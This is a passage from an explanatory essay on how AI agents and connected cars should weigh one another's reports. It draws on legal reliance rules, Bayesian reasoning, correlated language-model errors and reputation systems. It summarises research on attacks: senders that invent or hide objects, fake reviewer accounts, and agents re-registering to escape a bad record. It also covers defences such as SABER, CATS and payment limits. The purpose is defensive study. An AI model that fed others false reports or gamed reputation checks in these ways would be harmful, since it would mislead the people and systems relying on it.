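| Another person, speaking as an expert | They had no reasonable grounds to believe that it was false, and did not believe that it was |
| A public official or official document | The same as for an expert |

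The test for the company's own statements is close to Fricker's rule, and the other two tests are close to Burge's. For example, a director must investigate what the company says about its new factory, but can accept the auditor's figures unless there is reason to doubt them. The company itself can use neither defence, as Bracewell's *Section 11 in Review* (2024) notes.

The lighter test is easier to accept because investors can sue the expert too. Under section 11, accountants, engineers and appraisers are liable for statements they prepared or certified if they agreed to be named as the source. To avoid liability, they have to show that they investigated reasonably first. This puts Moran's assurance into statute, and it suggests a fair arrangement for AI agents. Buyers have good reason to check a result less when the research company puts its name to it and accepts liability for it, but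 not when the company disclaims all liability.

The director must also have had no reasonable grounds to believe that the registration statement misrepresented the expert's report. An operator whose orchestrator dropped the expert's warning would fail that test. The company register is an official document, but that alone does not make a research agent's summary of it one.

Even under the lighter test, warning signs can make it unreasonable to rely on a report without checking it. After an accounting scandal brought down the telecoms company WorldCom, its underwriters argued that they had relied on audited accounts. In 2004, a federal judge refused to clear them without a trial, because a jury might find that WorldCom's costs, which were unusually low compared with its competitors', should have prompted them to investigate.

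Delaware's rule for company directors is more generous. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers and employees. Directors may also rely on an outsider if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise, and if the person was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. The statute does not require directors to repeat the expert's work.

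Personal interest can weaken the protection. According to *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, the Delaware Court of Chancery has limited it to directors with no personal stake in the transaction who are accused of carelessness. The article argues that directors with a stake should also be protected if they relied honestly on expert advice. The court's caution makes sense for agents. A vendor that earns a commission on every payment its purchasing agent makes has a reason to welcome a report marked "verified", so its reliance on that report deserves closer scrutiny.

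The Delaware rule also protects only the directors, and the same statute requires directors to be human. If a board properly relies on a research report and the company loses money as a result, the directors may owe nothing, but the company must recover the money from the research firm or bear the loss.

### When the purchasing agent may pay

All of these rules put conditions on trust. Delaware directors may rely only on a carefully chosen source that is competent in the subject. Section 11 applies its lighter test only to statements by experts and officials. German doctors may rely on a qualified colleague who is working in that colleague's own field. In all three systems, people may no longer simply trust the source once something suggests a mistake.

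The stakes matter too, though Delaware's statute does not mention them. Section 11 uses the standard of a prudent person managing their own property, who would presumably check more carefully before a large purchase. German courts are more explicit. In one case, a landlord stacked renovation waste by a staircase, and an arsonist set fire to it, killing seven people. A Stuttgart court found no breach of duty because such a crime was too unlikely, but it said that people must secure weapons and explosives much more carefully.

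Suppose the buyer tested the research company's agent on 200 suppliers whose status it already knew, and the agent did well. The purchasing agent now asks it whether a new supplier is on the company register. The research agent answers "found on the register today", nothing in the purchasing agent's files suggests otherwise, and the invoice is for £2,000. The purchasing agent should be allowed to pay without checking the register itself, and if the answer was carelessly wrong, the research company should bear the loss. Even Fricker could accept this, because the buyer's tests supplied the positive reasons she requires.

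The answer changes if the purchasing agent found the research agent in a public directory a minute earlier. Nobody chose the source with care, so the buyer should bear at least part of the loss. The buyer could still show care if it had told its agent to use only companies that an independent body had tested, since Delaware directors can also leave the choice of source to someone acting for the company.

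The answer also changes if the question falls outside the research company's field. A company that searches registers may know nothing about bank accounts. If its agent still replies "bank details verified", the company is careless to claim more than it checked, but the buyer should have asked how the company could know.

Warning signs matter most if the purchasing agent already had them. The invoice might give a bank account in a different country from the supplier's registered address, or the report might spell the company's name slightly differently. In the breast-screening case, the Bundesgerichtshof cited an earlier ruling that an anaesthetist who orders a chest X-ray before a knee operation cannot ignore a visible lung tumour just because the X-ray was for a different purpose. Similarly, a purchasing agent that opened a file to find a delivery address should not be able to ignore a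 fraud alert in it.

In the altered Austin case, the robotaxi company would likewise lose the right to rely on the answer because the car's own cameras contradicted it, even if the company had chosen its contractor carefully.

These rules are harder to apply to messages from passing cars, because the receiving car cannot choose the sender. German drivers cannot choose who else is on the road either, but those other drivers have passed a driving test. A signed V2X message gives less assurance, because its data can be wrong even when the signature is valid. Default trust would be easier to defend if the approval authority also tested the accuracy of the data each car model sends, as 5GAA's proposed trust levels might allow.

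Finally, if the invoice is for £200,000, even a buyer with a well-tested source and no warning signs should phone the supplier, unless the research company knew the sum and had agreed to cover a loss of that size.

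## How an agent can weigh and check a report

It would be unfair to blame a robotaxi company for skipping a check that could not have helped. How much a check helps depends on how likely the report already was to be true and whether the check adds new information. A car or a purchasing agent can estimate both if it has its sources' error rates.

### One report, two reports and a copy

Suppose an obstacle is hidden behind a parked van on 1% of streets. A car that can see behind the van reports an obstacle 95% of the time when there is one and 2% of the time when there isn't. If that car reports an obstacle to a robotaxi, the report has only about a 32% chance of being right.

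Out of 10,000 such streets, 100 have an obstacle, and the car reports 95 of them. The other 9,900 streets are clear, but the car wrongly reports an obstacle on 198 of them. That makes 293 reports, of which 95 are true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(obstacle, given a report) = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32

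The result is low because obstacles are rare. If 20% of streets had one, the same report would make an obstacle about 92% likely.

Suppose a second car, equally accurate and with its own view, also reports the obstacle. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 true reports but only about 4 of the 198 false ones, so the probability rises to about 96%. If the second car only repeats the first car's message, it repeats true and false reports alike, and the probability stays at 32%.

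Silence can also be evidence. If a car with a clear view behind the van reports nothing, the probability of an obstacle falls from 1% to about 0.05%. Silence from a car that cannot see behind the van should not change that probability. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system that divides the road into a grid and uses Bayes' rule to update each square, one car's observations at a time. A car does not affect squares outside its field of view.

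The system was tested at a roundabout, using a simulator and a real vehicle. With six connected cars, it found 94% of the occupied squares, compared with 82% for one car alone. But only 87% of the squares it marked as occupied really were, down from 94% for one car, so combining the reports also produced more false obstacles. The calculation assumes that the cars' observations are independent.

### Where a report came from

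The robotaxi can tell a second observation from a copy only if it knows where the report's information came from. According to *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026), a car may include only information it collected itself in its V2X messages, so that errors do not spread from car to car. Reports of an obstacle from two cars should therefore come from two sets of sensors.

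However, V2X networks also try to save radio capacity. A car that has received another car's report of an obstacle may leave the obstacle out of its own next message as redundant. The robotaxi then receives one report although two cars detected the obstacle, and its estimate stays at 32% when it could have been 96%. Silence also becomes harder to interpret, since a silent car may have detected nothing or may have omitted a report as redundant. For safety-critical objects, a short confirmation from the second car would be worth the extra radio capacity.

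Business agents have the same problem when they pass on what they have read. If three research agents all call a supplier genuine after reading the supplier's own website, the purchasing agent has only one source, written by the supplier. The purchasing agent can notice this if each report names its source and the date.

### When separate agents make the same mistake

Agents that look for themselves can still have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make the same mistakes. Two cars with the same detection software might both mistake a reflection for a pedestrian. Suppose that when one car reports a false obstacle, the other makes the same mistake half the time. The second car would then confirm 99 of the 198 false reports, and an obstacle that both cars report would have only about a 48% chance of being real.

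Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On average, the two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset, where chance would have produced about 13%, and 60% of the time on another. More accurate models tended to agree more often when they were wrong.

A majority vote helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote the ones that were right.

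*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their votes, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

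Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the problem with 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model hardly helped, because the model nearly always repeated its mistakes. Models from different families also shared many errors. The correlation in the underlying judgements (a different measure from ρ above) averaged about 0.6. Li and Hai's formula for a simplified group implies that if each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote will still be wrong about 14% of the time, however many agents vote.

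A purchasing agent that has one language model's opinion of a supplier should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, such as a phone call or a bank record, before it asks another model.

### What a track record is worth

These calculations need error rates, and a receiver that has not tested a sender may have to estimate them from the sender's past reports. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple method:

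expected reliability = (good + 1) ÷ (good + bad + 2)

The formula treats every agent as if it had started with one good report and one bad one, so an agent with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. This prevents a short record from counting for too much. An agent with no history scores 0.5, and one with a single good report scores 0.67 rather than 1. With 80 good reports and 20 bad ones, the score is 0.79, close to the actual share of good reports, 0.8.

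A single accuracy score can hide the type of error that matters. In the earlier example, a car that never reported an obstacle would be right on 99% of the streets, but its reports would be useless. The robotaxi needs separate records of how often a sender misses real obstacles and how often it reports ones that aren't there.

The formula also assumes that an agent's reliability stays the same over time, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, but a software update can change it suddenly. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor, which gives older reports less weight. Suppose each report counts for 10% less every time a newer one arrives. An agent with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones would then score 0.66 if the bad ones were the latest and 0.79 if they were the earliest. Reducing the weight of older reports faster reveals a decline sooner but leaves less evidence to judge the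 agent by.

Agents can also escape a bad record by changing their names. An agent with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones scores 0.25, but returns to 0.5 if it re-registers as a newcomer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behaviour. The link to the operator matters most for liability, because the operator can be sued.

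ERC-8004, a public blockchain registry for AI agents, shows how badly an open reputation system can work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied its records on three blockchains from January to May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and listed at least one service address. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. Posting a review typically cost less than six US cents, and few reviews were tied to a verifiable transaction.

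*AgentValve* (2026) adds that one top-scoring review was enough to lift a typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. It warns that a buyer's possible loss has no limit if its agent turns such a score directly into a payment decision. In court, a score like this would be weak evidence that the buyer chose its research agent with care.

An agent may have built an honest record on easy work. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other. One defence is to give more weight to reviews of large transactions. A purchasing agent should also keep a separate record for each type of question, so that 98 correct reports about well-known companies do not raise its trust in a report about an obscure one.

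### When a check is worth its cost

Under Learned Hand's formula, a check is worth making if its burden is less than the loss it prevents on average. An agent can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability needed to calculate that average.

Suppose 2% of new suppliers are fake. The research agent clears 99% of genuine suppliers but also 10% of fake ones. Once it reports "supplier verified", the probability that the supplier is fake falls from 2% to about 0.2%. The buyer can still make a £5 phone call that would expose 80% of the remaining fakes.

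| Invoice | Average loss without the call | Average loss the call prevents | Worth £5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | £4.11 | £3.29 | No |
| £20,000 | £41 | £33 | Yes |
| £200,000 | £411 | £329 | Yes |

On these figures, the call pays for itself on invoices above about £3,000. Checks can also raise false alarms. If the call wrongly held up 1% of genuine suppliers, at a cost of £100 each time, the threshold would rise to about £3,600.

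The 80% must refer to fake suppliers that have already fooled the research agent. A second research agent that reads the same fake website might expose only 5% of them, which would save about £21 on a £200,000 invoice and almost nothing on a small one. A check is also worthless if the buyer would pay regardless of the result.

The same reasoning applies when several agents vote on whether to approve something. If approving a bad case does much more harm than rejecting a good one, the buyer should require more than a simple majority. Li and Hai found that setting the required number of approvals according to the harm from each kind of error cut the average loss by about 13% compared with simple majority voting. Also accounting for correlated errors increased the reduction to nearly 16%.

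### Ways to check

The quickest check is whether a report is plausible. The receiver can check whether the sender could have seen the reported object, or whether an invoice is dated before the supplier existed. Antonopoulos and colleagues suggest that if a car claims to be in another car's field of view, the other car should be able to see it. *SafeCoop* (2025), a safety system for cars that exchange messages in ordinary language, also looks for sudden changes from a sender's previous message. But a false report about a parked supplier van or an ordinary-looking company will pass these checks.

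The receiver can also look for itself or repeat the work. A robotaxi can point its cameras at the reported position, and a purchasing agent can search the company register again. This is usually the best check when possible, because it does not depend on the sender's honesty or skill. Repeating a calculation, however, catches only mistakes in the arithmetic, not in the figures used.

If the receiver cannot look for itself, it can consult another source, though a majority is not always the best guide. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) ranks cars by how well each is placed to see a pedestrian, using distance and viewing angle. In one version, a car changes its conclusion only if two better-placed cars both disagree with it. Ranking the cars this way makes sense when three distant cars see nothing and one nearby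 car sees a child. But the method depends on the cars giving their positions honestly, and a car with a good view may still have a faulty camera.

Sometimes the sender can attach evidence. If the research agent includes an extract that the company register has dated and digitally signed, the purchasing agent can check the signature and need not trust the research agent about what the register contained. A car could send part of its camera image for the robotaxi to check with its own detection software. This takes more radio capacity, and someone who controls the sending car could alter the image before signing it.

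Finally, the receiver may be able to choose an action that is reasonably safe whether the report is true or false. The robotaxi should brake hard if the probability of an obstacle multiplied by the harm of hitting it is greater than the harm of braking. Suppose hitting the obstacle would do 100 units of harm. On an empty road, a hard stop might do 1 unit, so it is justified if an obstacle is more than 1% likely. With a van close behind, the stop might do 40 units, so an obstacle must be more than 40% likely. Two independent reports are enough to justify braking in front of the van, but a single report is not, even if another agent repeats it.

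With only one report, the taxi should slow gently. If slowing does 2 units of harm and prevents even a quarter of the harm from a real obstacle, it is worthwhile at a 32% chance that the obstacle is real. But if cars slowed for every doubtful message, anyone able to send such messages could disrupt traffic.

### Agreement without truth

Sometimes several machines must act on the same report, but a faulty sender may send them different versions. For example, the leading lorry in a convoy might signal the others either to brake or to keep going. If a fault made it signal one lorry to brake and the lorry behind to keep going, the two could collide.

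*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that a group of machines needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are faulty and may send any message. The paper presents the machines as generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan.

If one of three lorries is faulty, a follower cannot identify it by comparing messages. Suppose a follower hears "brake" from the leader, but the other follower says the leader told it to keep going. Either the leader sent conflicting orders or the other follower misreported its order, and the first follower cannot tell which.

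With four lorries, each of the three followers passes the order it received to the other two, then acts on the majority of the three orders it has. If one follower is faulty, the other two still have a majority for the leader's real order. If the leader is faulty and sends conflicting orders, all three followers compare the same set of orders, so they make the same choice. If there is no majority, they use a fixed default, such as braking.

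The result assumes that messages between working lorries arrive unchanged, that each receiver knows who sent a message, and that a missing message can be noticed. The method also assumes that every lorry can contact every other lorry. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 to cope with one faulty lorry among four to 156 to cope with two among seven.

If members sign their messages and no one can forge a working member's signature, the group can reach agreement however many members are faulty, because a follower can show the others the exact order that the leader signed. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, showed that this is also true if faulty members can withhold messages but cannot misreport them.

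However, the working lorries may all agree on something false. If the leader's radar falsely detects an obstacle and the leader sends every lorry the same order, the method works, but the whole convoy brakes unnecessarily. Lamport and colleagues said that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution can only ensure that all recipients use the same value. They recommended separate input devices for important information, such as several radars in a missile defence system.

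The limit on faulty members is also hard to guarantee in an open network. One person might control several agents that appear to be separate, or a shared software bug might make four lorries faulty at once. For a buyer deciding whether to pay an invoice, agreement among agents matters much less than whether any of them has reliable evidence about the supplier.

### Estimating trust between cars

A connected car may receive reports about dozens of objects from one sender. If it keeps a single score for that sender, a dangerous false report can barely lower the score when most of the other reports are true. If a sender reports 20 real vehicles and one imaginary vehicle in each of ten messages, it has made 200 good reports and 10 bad ones, and the beta formula gives it a score of 0.95. A separate score for its reports about the imaginary vehicle would be 0.08.

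Hallyburton and Pajic's *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to estimate how far to trust each sender and each reported object at the same time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, argue that such systems suffer from this dilution. Their own system, SABER, keeps MATE's general estimate and adds a closer examination of suspicious reports:

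1. It tracks each sender's reports about each nearby object over time. A running total rises when the sender omits an established object it should be able to see, or reports an object that does not match the established ones. The total falls when the sender's reports are consistent, but never below zero.
2. When the total passes a threshold, SABER examines that sender's reports about that object more closely. It sets the threshold using data from honest cars, so that ordinary mistakes rarely trigger this step.
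3. It estimates whether the object exists from the other cars' reports, giving more weight to reliable cars and leaving out the suspect sender.
4. It gives the sender a separate beta score for that object. A contradiction counts heavily if the other cars' evidence is strong, and not at all if they are evenly split.
5. The sender's final score is the lower of its general score and its worst score for any object under examination. SABER flags the sender if the result is below 0.1.

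Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases from OPV2V, a public set of simulated driving scenes, with three to five connected cars in each scene. The false sender hid real objects in 341 cases and invented objects in 347. Each main test had ten honest frames followed by ten with false information.

When the cars shared lists of detected objects and the sender invented one, SABER caught every false sender and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest cars. MATE caught 11.4% of false senders and wrongly flagged 10.1% of honest cars. When the sender hid an object, MATE caught more false senders than SABER (97.2% versus 90.3%) but also wrongly flagged more honest cars (14.5% versus 3.5%).

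Cars can also share partly processed sensor data. Liu and colleagues compared two more systems for this kind of sharing: ROBOSAC, which checks groups of senders against the receiver's own detections, and LUCIA, which looks for disagreement in the processed data. The table gives the results for one type of attack on a single object.

| System | False senders caught, invented object | Honest cars flagged | False senders caught, hidden object | Honest cars flagged |
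|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | 87.6% | 1.4% | 85.9% | 1.3% |
| MATE | 34.3% | 20.7% | 94.7% | 26.0% |
| LUCIA | 27.1% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| ROBOSAC | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

False alarms matter because a robotaxi that distrusts a quarter of honest cars will ignore many true warnings. LUCIA detected more false senders than SABER in an attack that disturbed all of the shared data, and SABER detected only 48.7% of them in a weaker attack that often failed to hide its target.

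Liu and colleagues also removed parts of SABER to see which ones mattered. When they let the suspect sender's own reports count as evidence that an invented object existed, detection fell from 100% to zero at the same threshold. Part of such a drop can come from a change in the scale of the scores, so they adjusted the threshold too, and the complete system still raised fewer false alarms.

*CATS* deals with a longer-term question, which is how cars can warn each other about a bad sender. A car compares each report with what its own sensors can see, and sends a central authority a vote for the sender if the report is right or against it if the report is wrong. If the car cannot tell, it does not vote. The authority then places each sender in one of three states:

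- **Trusted.** Other cars may use its reports in their driving decisions.
- **Untrusted.** Other cars check its reports but do not act on them, which lets it rebuild its reputation.
- **Banned.** It may not share reports or vote, and the authority revokes its certificates.

A sender can become untrusted quickly, but the authority bans it only after other cars vote against it in two separate time windows. Each car can vote against only a limited number of others, so a few dishonest cars cannot easily get many honest ones banned. Receiving cars also compare reports from trusted senders and reject the minority version.

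*CATS* tested the system in simulations of Berlin and Boston at rush hour, with an average of more than 27,000 vehicles on the road. Between 0.2% and 20% of them had faulty sensors or deliberately switched between true and false reports. On average, the system let through 230 times fewer bad messages than the next best system tested, but blocked about four times as many good ones. In one Boston test where 5% of vehicles misbehaved, the system let through about 0.05% of bad messages and blocked about 0.7% of good ones.

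The system banned a misbehaving vehicle in less than 58 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h travels about 800 metres in that time, so a ban mainly protects cars that meet the sender later. The first car to receive a false report benefits more from the comparison with other senders, if any are nearby.

Both sets of results come from simulated traffic. They show that checking can work when several honest cars see the same thing, but a manufacturer would still need road tests to know how often that happens on real roads.

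### Reports that nobody can check in time

A receiver has no independent check on an object that only the sender can see. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this for SABER, and *CATS* casts no vote in such cases. These cases could be common. In the *CATS* simulations, cars could receive messages from up to 400 metres away, but their sensors had a range of only 30 metres. At 50 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in about two seconds, so it may have little time to react once it can see the reported position for itself.

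A second report may not be enough to check the first. If a robotaxi trusts two cars equally, and one reports that the road is clear while the other reports that it is blocked, the robotaxi can tell that one of them is wrong but not which. It needs a third observation, a better view of the road, or a clear difference between the two cars' records.

Very short errors are also hard to catch. SABER may miss false information that lasts only one or two frames, or that moves from one object to another before enough evidence builds up. When cars shared lists of objects, SABER detected invented objects much better when attacks lasted ten frames rather than seven. At ten frames a second, a car going 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in those three extra frames.

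Business agents usually have more time, but some of their reports concern events that left no independent record. A research agent may say that it spoke to the supplier's director yesterday. The purchasing agent can ask for a recording or call the director itself, but it can't repeat yesterday's conversation, and a log written by the research agent is just another report from the same agent. Other reports concern the future, such as a promise that goods will arrive on Friday, and nobody can check those yet.

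The relying agent can still limit the damage before such a report arrives. A buyer can pay a small deposit and release the rest after delivery. A robotaxi can approach blind junctions more slowly. With firm braking on a dry road, it stops in about 14 metres from 50 km/h once the brakes take hold, but in about 5 metres from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, it can therefore wait longer to check the report with its own cameras before it has to brake.

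## How well language-model agents weigh reports from other agents

A buyer can give its purchasing agent access to the company register, but the agent may still accept a false report without checking it there. If language-model agents check reports badly, a court has to decide whether their operator was careless to leave the checking to them. Researchers usually test how well a model checks reports by showing it answers from other agents, called peers, and deliberately making some of them wrong.

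### When both peers are wrong

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small language models questions along with the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The models could also see both peers' answers to five earlier questions, but not which answers were correct, so they had to work out which peer had been reliable. The researchers trained the models by rewarding correct final answers, then changed the peers' behaviour in the test.

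The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5-3B on Math500, a set of maths problems. The same model scored 64.9% when the researchers trained and tested it without peers.

| Peers' answers in the test | Model sees answers only | Model also sees reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable peer right, as in training | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Reliable peer wrong, unreliable peer right | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

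The middle row suggests that the model gave little weight to the peers' records. If it had followed the reliable peer, its score would have fallen sharply when that peer gave a wrong answer. Instead, it mostly chose whichever answer looked better.

When both peers were wrong, Qwen 2.5-3B did far worse than it could have done alone. Its training probably explains much of this, because in every training example one of the two peers was right, so the model could do well by choosing between their answers without solving the problem itself. Because of this training, and because the model is very small by current standards, the 5.4% result is a poor estimate of how agents in general would behave. But a company that trains its purchasing agent on a year of mostly honest reports could teach it the same habit of choosing between reports without checking them.

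### Judging the source before the answer

Zhou and colleagues propose splitting the task into two steps:

1. The model sees only the earlier questions and answers. It summarises how reliable each peer has been and, in one version, names the most trustworthy.
2. The model sees its own summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, and then gives its answer.

The first step leaves out the new answers, so the model cannot judge who is reliable by whose latest answer seems right. The researchers also rewarded the model for naming the right peer. Qwen's score on Math500 rose from 73.0% to 81.1% with only answers visible, and from 86.5% to 100% with reasoning visible too. When the researchers added the same reward without separating the steps, the answers-only score fell to 62.2%.

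Larger models benefited without extra training. In a harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three were always wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the method raised GPT-5.2's score from 92.5% to 97.5% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 90% to 100%. (The test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 points.)

The method can backfire when a trusted peer makes a mistake. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 96.7% to 46.7% when the peer with the good record gave wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, perhaps because it did more checking of its own. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% by itself but 35% when all four peers were wrong. When it could also consider a solution it had produced independently, its score rose to only 55%.

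A software update could suddenly make a research company's reports unreliable. The first false report is more dangerous if the buyer's purchasing agent has learned to trust the company because of its good track record.

### Following the crowd

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a unanimous group of peers regularly overrode a model's own answer, even on factual questions. Models also adopted wrong answers more often from peers that seemed similar to them. This is a problem because similar models often make the same mistakes. Disagreement among the peers usually made models conform less, even if the dissenting peer was also wrong. But on multiple-choice questions, one peer that gave the correct answer made most of the tested models conform more.

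Small early errors can also grow as agents copy one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

Seeing the counts shifted every model's choices away from those it made independently. When the list put the most popular songs first, the average shift was about four times as large as in an earlier experiment with people. In all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to real songs and downloaded them.

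More capable models generally followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. However, resistance in one task may not carry over to another. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was among the models that shifted less over songs, but it scored 35% when its peers were all wrong.

An agent choosing between songs had little reason to go against the others' choices, because there was no correct answer. Whether a supplier is on the register is a matter of fact, but if purchasing agents can see how many others have approved a supplier, a few early mistakes could still lead to hundreds of approvals that look like separate checks.

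### Learning when to stop checking

An agent can also fail by checking everything. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested six models in a game where four agents must escape from a room. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when an agent offers a password made from all four answers. An agent can pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle. A wrong password kills the agent that offers it, but if no agent offers a password, the game removes one agent at random.

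Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen controlled how reliable the fourth was. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. When the fourth agent was always right, checks per game fell from 2.8 to 0.4 for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. They barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 6.2 to 5.7.

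The more capable models started checking again after a failure, even though they had to infer from conflicting answers or a failed password that the fourth agent had been wrong. GPT-5.1 mostly checked the agent that had failed, while Claude Opus 4.6 checked the whole team more. The Claude models' suspicion of the failed agent lasted longer when its two failures were close together than when they were far apart.

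Chen argues that regulators should not require the maximum possible amount of checking. In the games with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but survived 43.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.1. Almost all of Gemini's deaths happened because nobody offered a password.

That argument depends on how dangerous waiting is. On Chen's figures, a wrong password killed GPT-5.1's agents about 5% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's less than 1% of the time. Delay is fatal in the game, but a purchasing agent can usually wait, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's caution would be much less of a fault there. The puzzles were also simple, and Chen ran each condition that included failures only ten times, so the results are better evidence of differences between these models than of how often agents fail at work.

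### Do errors multiply between agents?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and software only joined their results, but 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked the results first.

Those figures estimate, from records of the agents' text, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not measure how many more tasks failed, so it would be wrong to tell a court that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent agents 63.0% and orchestrated teams 53.7%. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the systems, their measure of error growth did not by itself predict success.

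Teams in which an orchestrator or the other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where results were mostly structured numbers. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent.

Orchestrated teams also left out established facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Orchestrators can therefore help prevent omissions, such as a dropped warning from a supplier report, although they can also make them. But teams that combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for teams with only an orchestrator.

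A 22.7% reduction leaves more than three-quarters of the errors in place. Orchestrated teams also took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and completed about a third as many tasks for the same amount of text.

Using a different model as the checker does not guarantee better results either. On a web-research task, orchestrated teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model. Yet a checker that is too similar may add nothing. Zhou and colleagues found that the Gemini 3 models gained little from a strong peer when that peer was Gemini 3 Flash, a model from the same family. A useful checker has to be good at the task and have access to information the first agent lacked, such as the company register.

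### Stopping a false belief from doing harm

An agent that believes a false report does less damage if something prevents it from acting on that belief. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated mining settlement with five agents. A central system checked each action an agent attempted against the true state of the settlement and blocked it if it was impossible. An outside source then told every agent about a batch of ore that had never existed.

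The researchers set in advance whether the agents trusted the source. Agents set to trust it accepted its claim and wasted about 900 actions per run, over a simulated week, on ore that was not there. Agents set to distrust it rejected the claim and wasted none. Agents with no trust test also accepted the claim and did about as badly as the trusting ones. The central system refused all 5,455 attempts that resulted from the false claim.

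These agents were not language models. They followed fixed rules and could not learn from a refusal, so they kept trying. In another test, where the equipment was already reserved, the rule-based agents tried about 41 times per run, while a language model in their place gave up after one to three refusals. A purchasing agent that uses a language model would therefore probably not repeat a refused payment hundreds of times.

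The experiment shows two kinds of protection. Agents that distrusted the source did not adopt the false belief or waste effort on it, but they would also have rejected a true claim from that source. The central system did not restrict what agents believed, but it prevented the false belief from changing anything in the settlement, without having to assess which sources were trustworthy.

A buyer can similarly protect itself with a payment system that accepts only approved accounts and amounts below a limit, whatever the purchasing agent believes. However, a payment system has much less information than the settlement's system, which had an exact record of what existed. For example, a payment to a fraudster looks valid if the fraudster's account is already on the approved list. Marsden and colleagues also did not test a capable agent that was looking for a way around the system.

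Another of their experiments shows why an agent should be free to say that it doesn't know. A rule-based tribunal had to explain collapses that saboteurs had caused in the mine. With access to the inhabitants' beliefs but no usable physical evidence, it blamed the wrong cause or person in 60 of 102 cases. Without those beliefs, it left all 102 unexplained. But when the researchers added truthful eyewitnesses, the beliefs helped the tribunal identify some saboteurs. A purchasing agent that must answer "genuine" or "fake" may turn weak reports into a confident mistake, so its operator should also let it answer "not confirmed".

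### Cars that send each other sentences

Some researchers want cars to send each other messages in ordinary language, such as a warning that a pedestrian may step out from the right. *SafeCoop* tested this in 32 simulated traffic scenarios, each with four connected cars driven by language models, and measured performance with a driving score, where higher is better.

| Condition | Driving score |
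|---|---|
| Cars cooperate, messages accurate | 55.94 |
| Cars drive without messages | 34.72 |
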